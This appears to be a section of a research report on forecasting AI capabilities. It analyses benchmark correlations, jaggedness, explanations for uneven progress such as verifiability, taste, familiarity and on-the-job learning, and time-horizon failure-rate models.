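Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed OpenLLM Leaderboard results on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. One factor explained 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. When Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's size, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 (both results are summarised in Zhu 2026, *One Capability or Many?*).

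Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size. He built an alternative statistical model in which an AI system's size affects its abilities and its abilities affect its scores, while allowing for measurement error. The dominant factor no longer appeared in this model, which predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than existing models that relate performance to scale.

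Zhu's study used a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. It covered 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, represent paid professional work or work with software tools. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reported the two hypotheses that failed.

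In a three-factor model, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. The four economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set. But when Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven, three factors accounted for 80.8% of the variation, slightly more than the 77.1% for the average of the other scores.

The improvement was too large to dismiss as sampling noise, and it also appeared for the other eight benchmarks. But it reversed when Zhu used decision-tree methods, which fit the data less well. The predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks, so the test doesn't measure how well academic scores alone predict economic ones.

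Researchers disagree about whether the common factor is weakening and what it represents. Krakauer thinks it is weakening, but Zhu still finds one dominant factor in a larger sample from 2026. Kearns treats the factor's link to model size as a distortion to remove, while Zhu stresses that the part linked to release date includes real progress.

Their numbers probably differ partly because they used different benchmarks. Burnham's data included video and computer use, where models from different companies diverge, and his first component captured only half the variance. Krakauer's core benchmarks contain no such tasks. Zhu excluded the only benchmark with images from the main analysis because too few models had scores on it.

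### The effect of a shared upward trend

Correlations between benchmarks look higher when the sample includes models from different years, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Opus beats GPT-2 at both software and mathematics, but that doesn't show whether a model unusually good at software for its time will also be unusually good at mathematics. Epoch AI, which cautions about this effect, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, 0.79 within a field and 0.68 across fields.

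For two benchmarks whose scores both rise over time, the correlation has two parts:

$$r=\sqrt{T_A T_B}+d\sqrt{(1-T_A)(1-T_B)}$$

*T* is the share of each benchmark's variance that a straight-line trend explains, and *d* is the correlation between the deviations from the two trends. In Krakauer's data, the trend explains 47% of the variance on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. The two benchmarks would correlate at 0.58 if the deviations were unrelated. The deviations correlate at 0.47, which raises the benchmarks' correlation to 0.76, so about three quarters of it comes from both scores rising.

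All three studies therefore repeated their analysis after removing the effect of release date or size.

| Study | Effect removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

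A common factor remains in Krakauer's and Zhu's data, though the size of the drop is uncertain. Zhu's 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points. In Krakauer's data, the average correlation between deviations on different benchmarks is 0.71, but pairs range from 0.47 (GSM8K and GPQA Diamond) to 0.90 (GSM8K and HumanEval, a coding benchmark).

If a forecaster expects scores on two benchmarks to rise by 20 points next year and both do, the raw correlation between the scores may go up, but neither forecast needs revising because both already included that progress. The forecaster needs the correlation between surprises, which describes how far performance on task B tends to exceed its forecast when performance on task A exceeds its own.

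Adjusting for date brings the correlation between benchmark scores closer to the correlation between forecast surprises, but the estimate could still be too low or too high. Researchers fit the trend line after seeing the results, which forecasters can't do. If all progress speeds up unexpectedly, every result beats its forecast, and the surprises correlate more strongly than the deviations from the fitted trend. The samples also include weaker and stronger models from the same period, which pushes the estimate up because weak models do badly on most benchmarks. These differences between models matter little to someone forecasting only the best score.

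The correlation between surprises on two tasks could be estimated directly from pairs of recorded surprises, but few exist. Steinhardt's contest supplies one pair a year for MATH and MMLU. Both scores were far above Hypermind's forecasts in 2022, but only the MMLU score was far above its forecast in 2023. Even ten independent pairs with a measured correlation of 0.5 would give a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.9. For now, forecasters have to choose a value partly by judgment, and should check how much their conclusions depend on it.

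### Updating one forecast after a surprise elsewhere

Suppose a forecaster expected 60% on a coding benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 40% on a judgment benchmark, with a standard deviation of 8. The coding result is 80%, which is two standard deviations above its forecast. If the two surprises follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, and the first is $z_A$ standard deviations, the forecast for the second task changes to

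$$\text{mean}=r\,z_A \qquad\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the forecaster should raise the judgment forecast by one of its original standard deviations, to 48%, and narrow its standard deviation to about 6.9 points.

If the judgment result is then exactly 40%, it matches the original forecast but falls 8 points (about 1.15 standard deviations) short of the revised one. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations.

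| Correlation of surprises | Revised judgment forecast | Shortfall if the result is 40% | Chance of 40% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.52 standard deviations | 30% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 1.15 standard deviations | 12% |
| 0.75 | 52% | 2.27 standard deviations | 1% |

The shortfall is also evidence about the correlation itself. This pair of results is only 1.7 times as likely if coding and judgment are uncorrelated as if their correlation is 0.5, but nearly 9 times as likely as if it is 0.75. The results are therefore fairly strong evidence against a close link, but they hardly distinguish a moderate link from none.

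The same reasoning applies to pass-or-fail tasks. Suppose the forecaster gave the system a 10% chance of passing a judgment task, where passing requires performance at least 1.28 standard deviations above expectations. If performance on the two tasks has a correlation of 0.5, the coding surprise raises the chance of passing to 37% and lowers the chance of failure from 90% to 63%.

With this change, a failure can multiply the probability of any hypothesis by at most 1.59, up from 1.11. A success on one task can therefore make an expected failure on another more informative, even though the failed task is the same. The forecaster should still score the original forecast at 90%, and use the revised probability only to decide what to learn from the failure.

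More successes of the same kind add little. If *n* tasks all beat their forecasts by *z* standard deviations, and their surprises correlate at *s* with each other and at *r* with the judgment task, the judgment forecast should rise by

$$\frac{n\,r\,z}{1+(n-1)s}$$

standard deviations. Suppose five coding benchmarks each come in two standard deviations above forecast, with *s* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.5. The first raises the judgment forecast by one standard deviation, and the other four together raise it by only another 0.19. Someone who added one standard deviation for each benchmark would expect far too much of the judgment task.

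A normal distribution fits poorly when scores are close to 0 or 100%, because they can't move far in one direction. Forecasters can reduce this problem by converting scores to ECI points before applying the formulas.

### The jaggedness index

Even if two abilities usually improve together, a model may be much better at one than the other. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an index in January 2026 for how uneven a model is compared with people. The first step is to compare the model's score on each task, $x_i$, with the human average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

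$$z_i=\max\left(-C,\min\left(C,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The limit *C*, for example 3, stops one vastly superhuman result from dominating the index. The jaggedness index is then the standard deviation of these values across *N* tasks:

$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

Morris and colleagues use two Gemini models and two tasks to illustrate a measure of how unevenly a model performs across tasks compared with people. The measure is zero if the model is equally far above or below people on every task. The tasks are AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics exam on which people average 6.24 correct answers with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the original ARC-AGI puzzles, on which people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

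| Model | AIME score | AIME *z* | ARC-AGI score | ARC-AGI *z* | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two *z* values. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on the exam. Morris and colleagues use the example to illustrate the method, but they also interpret the fall as Gemini becoming smoother, which two tasks are too few to establish.

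Adding one task could reverse the result. Suppose both models were two standard deviations below people at planning an event. The index over three tasks would then rise slightly, from 1.70 for the older model to 1.76 for the newer one, because the newer model would have improved on the other two tasks but not on planning, widening the gap between them.

The exam also has a maximum score, which gives a *z* value of only 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room to improve in mathematics but plenty on the puzzles. The gap could therefore have narrowed even if the model's underlying mathematical ability had grown faster than its ability on the puzzles.

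The human baselines also differ, since the exam compares models with experts and the puzzles compare them with people in general. If a baseline from people in general put both models at the limit of 3 in mathematics, their indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3. The index would still fall, but both models would look considerably more jagged.

Comparing two models also shows only one change over time, which could reflect what Google prioritised for a single release. To establish a trend, researchers would need to choose a broad set of tasks and a consistent human baseline in advance, then calculate the index across several generations of models.

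## What uneven results suggest about how AI systems improve

Correlations between benchmarks show how closely AI systems' abilities have improved together, but they don't explain why some abilities improved faster than others. Researchers have offered four main explanations. AI systems may do best where results are easy to check. Their judgment may improve more slowly than their other skills. They may depend on patterns that were common in their training data, or they may be poor at learning something new in the middle of a task. All four are consistent with a year in which AI systems settled open problems in mathematics but did not organise a wedding, though each gives forecasters a different reason to expect the next success.

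### Ease of checking

Ryan Greenblatt gave a detailed version of this explanation in early 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). He was writing about software tasks whose results a program can test quickly and cheaply, especially those that require only ideas already on the internet. Models are particularly good at writing a replacement for an existing program, because the original gives the correct output for any input and the model can compare its own program's output with it as many times as needed.

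Checks that are quick and easy to run help at two stages. In training, a developer can reward the model for passing them and use the scores to choose between training methods. When the model works on a task, it can write its own tests, run its code against them, fix what failed and repeat. A bad decision rarely ruins the project because a later test usually exposes it. Several copies of the model can write tests separately, so that they don't all rely on one faulty set.

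On some tasks, developers can check a model's answers but the model can't. For example, a developer may know how a past experiment turned out and can reward correct predictions of the result, but the model has no way to test its prediction. Greenblatt thinks models do far worse on these tasks than on tasks they can check themselves, and only somewhat worse still on tasks that nobody can check easily. If so, most of the benefit comes from the model checking its work as it goes. Developers who write answer keys for a new field would then gain less than they hope, unless they also give the model a way to test its work.

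#### The twentyfold gap

Greenblatt had expected the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. He later estimated that it was about twenty times as long, and thought well over a hundred times was plausible. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. A fourfold gap would therefore mean a horizon of 48 hours on the easily checked tasks, or a little over a working week. A twentyfold gap would mean six working weeks, and a hundredfold gap about seven months of work.

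He also directly estimated the horizon on the easily checked tasks, putting it between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026. A month of full-time work is roughly 170 hours, or 14 times METR's figure, and three years is about 500 times that figure. METR's figure is also very uncertain, so "twentyfold" is a rough central guess. The horizon at 90% success was much shorter. He thought horizons on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, which would make them 40 to 60 times shorter than on the easily checked tasks.

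Only part of his evidence was public. Anyone could look at the C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely by itself, or at the benchmark scores of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, both of which had exceeded his expectations. But he also relied on cybersecurity results he would not describe, findings that METR and Epoch AI had not yet released, and his own experiments, whose tasks he kept secret.

Two of those experiments were software projects that Greenblatt thought would take people 3 to 30 person-years each. The AI system did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one, it matched or nearly beat a large commercial program in some respects, but its version had bugs and missing features. In the other, the result was mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance and sometimes had to tell the system to keep going. These estimates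 measure progress on unfinished projects, whereas a time horizon is based on which tasks a system passes or fails. Converting one into the other takes judgment that outsiders can't check.

In another experiment, the system had to improve an already well-optimised piece of AI research. It made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, and spent most of its time on small adjustments because it was bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. Greenblatt describes the task as easy to check, so being easy to check was not enough by itself. He also considered whether results on METR's suite lagged only because METR used a weaker scaffold. He expected a better scaffold to help moderately, but attributed most of the gap to the tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results in which models were stronger at coding than at judgment. These results are public evidence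 for the direction of the gap, but not for its size.

#### Other differences between tasks

Easily checked software has other advantages for AI. Toner points out that some work is adversarial, with customers or hackers trying to trick the system, and that some requires being physically present, such as walking through a venue. A programming project usually involves neither, and the model can read all the code. These advantages can't explain much of the twentyfold gap, because METR's tasks share most of them, but they could explain a good deal of the difference between writing software and planning a wedding.

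Tasks that are hard to check may also not stay that way. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, could reproduce a published AI safety study in which two programs argue about which digit an image shows, and a judge sees only the six pixels they reveal. Each model had three attempts, which were scored against 14 requirements for a correct version. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

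A test that a model passes only by meeting every requirement can hide this kind of progress. Suppose a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 98% | 75% |

Someone who recorded only passes would barely notice the improvement from 50% to 80%. According to the essay, the task would also have looked impossible to check in 2023, because the models' attempts were too poor for a grader to tell better from worse.

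That argument is weaker for original research. Someone could write down 14 requirements because the study already existed, but a new research question has no such list. The warning about pass marks still applies to any forecaster who has been counting expected failures on judgment tasks. Five failures in a row are compatible with steady improvement, and partial scores would show that improvement where a grader can give them.

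### Slower growth of judgment

Greenblatt also argued that models have poor taste and judgment in many fields, meaning they are bad at making decisions when the answer isn't straightforward. He thought taste and judgment were improving substantially more slowly than models' general ability to carry out tasks. When he tried to automate small AI safety projects, bad judgment was the biggest obstacle. He often compensated by having the system do the project far more thoroughly than a person would, which involved a lot of low-value work.

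Greenblatt's tentative explanation was that taste may come mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and may carry over poorly from one field to another. He thought pretraining was improving perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall, so taste would improve at about that slower pace outside the fields where developers train intensively. If so, AI systems should show good taste in heavily trained fields and poor taste elsewhere, with broad gains when a company releases a model with much better pretraining. He thought 2026 might bring such gains.

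#### TasteVal

The best evidence against a general lag comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research taste from P-Zero Research. *TasteVal* separates taste from programming skill by dividing the work between two AI agents. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing which documents to train a small language model on. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

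Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. The best expert attempt on each task is the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the multiplier is 2.

GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. Greenblatt wrote in his post that matching top experts' efficient use of expensive resources seemed "at least several years away". For experiments on a single chip, that forecast now looks too slow.

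But how fast taste has improved depends on the measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the quality of the final results, not how quickly models reached them, performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have become much quicker at matching what an expert can achieve, but the quality of their final results has improved at the same rate as before.

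The benchmark's tasks are also designed to be easy to check. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes, and the model sees a score after each successful experiment. To find out how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn reran four tasks without telling the model how they would score it.

| Model | Multiplier with scores | Multiplier without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

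Hiding the scores cut both multipliers by at least half, but with four tasks the drops were not statistically significant. The experts had worked with scores, so the right-hand column probably understates how well the models compare with people. The newer model was 8 times as efficient as the older one with scores and about 9.5 times as efficient without them, so the progress was not limited to tasks with a ready-made check. One reason may be that both models built their own test sets in almost every run, and Opus 5 built better ones.

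A related experiment found slower progress. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing them. Their errors have shrunk gradually since GPT-4 Turbo, and the best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. This measure and the multiplier use scales too different to compare exactly, but models seem to have improved faster at learning from a series of results than at predicting a result in advance.

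Jaffe and Sherburn also used a language model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most tuned a known method or combined several, and none introduced a component that was new to the literature. They also classified the experts' submissions, and none of those did either, so this may not be a weakness specific to AI. The tasks may be too small, or too easy to improve with known methods, to show who can invent something. The AI company Prime Intellect found a similar pattern when it had models look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 chose and interpreted experiments far better than other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

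#### Judgment without feedback

Two other tests require a decision before any results are available. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers rate research proposals, discuss their disagreements and rate them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt confident and one proposal scored at least two points higher out of five. Models had to identify which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, was right on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, although both were among the strongest models at carrying out long tasks.

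A score of 60% on 92 pairs is just under two standard deviations above guessing, so the ranking of the models means little. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had used very little reasoning and no web search. More time might change both figures. Answers are scored against the researchers' preferences, so a model that disagreed with them for good reasons would lose marks.

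In the other test, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language technology. The models proposed and ranked 415 small follow-up experiments, and a separate system attempted them all. Three AI models then judged the results and considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The six models' top choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the first experiment each model wrote down.

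| Test | Decision | Feedback before deciding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Which experiment to run next | Scores of earlier experiments | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
| TASTE | Which of two proposals is better | None | Best model 60%, researchers 77% |
| rTaste | Which of its own experiments matters most | None | No clear gain over the first one written |

These results count against the claim that judgment as a whole improves slowly. Models judge well when they can try something and see a score, and badly when they have to choose in advance. Slow improvement in judgment therefore seems to be largely another effect of how easy a task is to check. Greenblatt also claims that taste comes from pretraining or from training in the same field. TasteVal is compatible with this claim, because AI companies have strong reasons to train their models in AI research.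 None of the three tests compares models that differ only in their pretraining, so they can't settle where taste comes from.

### Reliance on familiar patterns

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tries to predict where language models will fail based on what they were trained to do. It argues that a model pretrained to predict the next word of internet text should do better on tasks that are common in that text, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

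Their argument for the second prediction uses Bayes' rule. A model looking for the most probable output given its input is in effect maximising

$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\times P(\text{output})$$

A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Each coded message decodes to only one sentence, so for a perfect decoder the first term would be zero for every other sentence, and the second term would not matter. But a model estimates the first term imperfectly, so it can give other sentences a value above zero, and the second term can then influence its answer.

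Suppose the correct sentence fits the coded message 20 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as common. The model will rate the wrong sentence 5 times as likely. If a better model calculates that the correct sentence fits 1,000 times as well, it will rate the correct one 10 times as likely. A better model therefore makes fewer mistakes, and the ones that remain should be concentrated where the right answer is most unusual.

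McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks. For several of the tasks, they compared a common version with a rare one that was no more complicated.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of three | 76% | Shift of two | 2% |
| Making an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
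| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Converting to Pig Latin | Usual ending | 39% | Invented ending | 13% |
| Calculating a formula | Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |

A person who can decode a message whose letters were shifted by three places can also decode one shifted by two. The three-letter shift is common in text because Julius Caesar used it. The researchers also tested sorting. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending numerical order appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, at 82% and 80%.

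GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time when it was a jumble. Unusual inputs mattered less, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted. Trouble with spelling didn't explain the results, since GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of the words in a separate test.

#### The follow-up on a reasoning model

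A year later the same researchers tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). They found that the difference between common and rare versions had nearly disappeared. o1-preview made second-letter acronyms correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

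o1-preview was still more accurate when the correct answer was more likely text. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Differences between common and rare versions of a task also reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with the letter *i*, the model was again better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Even when it was equally accurate on both versions, it sometimes wrote far more reasoning for the rare one.

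Language models far surpassed GPT-4's 3% within about a year. McCoy and colleagues had not treated that figure as a limit, and claimed only that some tasks would be harder than others. Their theory is good at ranking tasks by difficulty, but it doesn't predict when a model will master any of them. It also can't be tested on tasks that have become easy, because a model that gets everything right has no errors to compare.

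The main objection today is that developers can make a rare task familiar to a model by generating millions of examples of it. A model that can run code can also decode any shift cipher with the same short program, and McCoy and colleagues suggested running code as a possible remedy. Their results come from models of 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how strong the effect is now. The effect should matter most in work that no short program can do and that people rarely write about, such as applying one organisation's unusual rules for approving expenses.

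### Weak learning on the job

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the ARC-AGI tests, François Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how well it performs tasks it has prepared for. He built the tests on that definition. A system might have learned thousands of skills in training and still be poor at picking up another from a few examples. It would then succeed at difficult work that resembles its training and fail at simple work that doesn't.

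Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The rules require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, and each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format, but its rules combine several steps, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with the puzzle games described earlier.

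| Version | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 competition) | 94.5% (by early 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 competition) | 72.9% (by early 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% (leading models) | 62.7% (September 2026, Standard harness) |

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports the later scores on the first two versions. They were achieved by a system that combined several models and cost about $11 per puzzle on the first version and $39 on the second. The winner of the 2025 competition used a small model, so the columns don't form a single trend. Still, AI systems took about five years to pass 50% on the first version, about a year on the second and six months on the third.

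#### How the theory changed

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, introduces the third version of the benchmark and interprets scores on the earlier ones. According to the paper, models with only pretraining retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, and even the latest still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Scores rose once systems began adapting while they worked on a puzzle. Some entrants trained their model further on each puzzle's examples, which raised the best competition score to 53.5% in 2024. The paper credits OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 with the first "non-zero fluid intelligence" in systems based on language models.

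*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the following year's competition, identifies the main source of progress as refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly improves a program or a model using feedback on how good the current version is. This is close to what Greenblatt saw in software. Grid puzzles suit the method because it is clear whether a candidate rule reproduces the example pairs.

The theory of what models lack is therefore narrower than it was. By 2026 ARC Prize's position was that reasoning models can automate work in any field where the underlying model knows enough and can get exact feedback on its answers. In its paper, ARC Prize objects to calling this jagged intelligence because it considers models limited to the reasoning they were trained on, whereas people can reason about subjects they know little about. It concludes that models have limited ability in new fields.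 The two conditions for automation, sufficient knowledge and exact feedback, overlap heavily with familiarity and ease of checking, so weak learning now mainly explains what happens when both are missing.

#### A fair retest or a moved target

There are good reasons to treat ARC-AGI-3 as a fair retest. The definition of intelligence has stayed the same since 2019, and the new version measures it more directly by counting the moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game. People can solve every game. The designers also tried to make the games different from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. The paper also defines beating the test in advance as matching people's efficiency, on average, in games the system has never seen.

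However, the paper itself calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target", and says that new versions become necessary as AI advances. ARC-AGI-3 requires exploration and choosing goals, which earlier versions did not. If designers keep looking for tasks that people can do and current models can't, models will score low at first whether or not the theory is right. The score of less than 1% at launch was therefore an expected failure and should hardly have changed anyone's view.

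The speed of later progress is more informative. ARC Prize wrote in the spring that reasoning models were limited in new domains, but by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and nearly 100% with its developer's memory features. This is substantial evidence against the claim for short games. When future versions of the benchmark launch, forecasters could make the test fairer by writing down how many months they expect models to take to reach 50% and what they would conclude from a shorter time.

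The evidence would be weaker if developers had trained their models on very similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that this may have happened with the puzzles in the first two versions of ARC-AGI, because a developer can generate and solve millions of puzzles and train a model on the solutions, leaving it little to work out. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the numbers that ARC files assign to each colour, although the prompt didn't mention them. The model's training material therefore probably included ARC data, but this doesn't show how much that data raised its score.

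Even a perfect score would leave much of learning on the job untested. The designers intended each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, but a new employee builds up knowledge of colleagues, customers and past mistakes over months. Success at short games is only indirect evidence that a system can do the same. Astra improved a lot with better memory features, which suggests that part of its difficulty was remembering what it had already worked out during a game.

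### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations can all be true at once, and their effects may multiply. If easy checking made the time horizon five times as long and familiar material made it four times as long, the two together would produce a twentyfold gap. Most real tasks also involve several of these causes. Coding is easy to check, common in training data and a priority for AI companies, while planning a wedding is hard to check, calls for judgment and requires learning what two particular people want. Forecasters therefore can't separate the explanations by comparing success at coding with failure at wedding planning, and need comparisons that change one thing at a time.

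| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of checking | The same model and task, with and without a score to consult | Much worse performance without the score | Efficiency fell by at least half on four TasteVal tasks, but the drop could be chance |
| Slower growth of judgment | Choices without feedback, by models that differ only in pretraining or in the fields they trained on | Better choices after better pretraining or training in the same field, and little gain from training in other fields | No direct comparison, though strong agents scored near chance on TASTE |
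| Reliance on familiar patterns | Common and rare versions of an equally complicated task, both easy to check | Better performance on the common version | A large difference for GPT-4, and for o1-preview mainly on harder versions |
| Weak learning on the job | Progress by people and models during a long, unfamiliar task | People improve with experience and the model doesn't | Rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3, whose games take people about 20 minutes or less |

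## From passing a test to doing useful work

All four explanations are about which tests AI systems will pass next. Many forecasts are about the practical effects, such as how much faster programmers will work and how much more software they will release. Benchmark scores are weaker evidence about those effects, because a system that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time and most jobs include work that no benchmark covers.

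### The constant-failure-rate model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert a 50% time horizon into one for a stricter standard, such as 80% or 99%. He suggested that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting minutes by how long a person would take. Its chance of completing the task then halves with each further 50% horizon:

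$$p(t)=2^{-t/H}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *H* is the 50% horizon, which works like a half-life. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. We would expect this pattern if a long task were a chain of steps and one unrepaired mistake ruined the result. It also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by carrying on, since a 50% chance of getting through one day gives it only a 25% chance of getting through two.

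Under this model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700. An agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon, which was METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of nearly four hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon does, or about two years after if they double every four months.

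The constant-failure-rate model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well. Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's figure was 15. The fit is much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27. For most AI systems, the predicted 80% horizon is likewise too long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

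METR reads the 50% and 80% time horizons off the same fitted curve, and the slope of that curve is uncertain for any single model. The gap between the horizons still matters when grading forecasts, because one release could beat a forecast of the 50% horizon and only match a forecast of the 80% horizon. Ord later noted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Opus 4.5 had a great 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon.

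### Why the failure rate seems to fall

In that later essay, from February 2026, Ord gave up the constant-rate hypothesis. He had seen a reanalysis of METR's data by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. It adds one parameter, *k*:

$$p(t)=2^{-(t/H)^k}$$

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the early part will probably finish. Hamilton estimated that *k* is between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

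| Task length | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

For the same 50% horizon, a lower *k* means more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. With a *k* of 0.6, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 minutes but still too long. Matching 27 minutes would take a *k* of about 0.48, which is nearer the human value. Ord had expected Hamilton to find a human-like *k* for Opus 4.5, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate, which used METR's newer data, was similar to those for other models.

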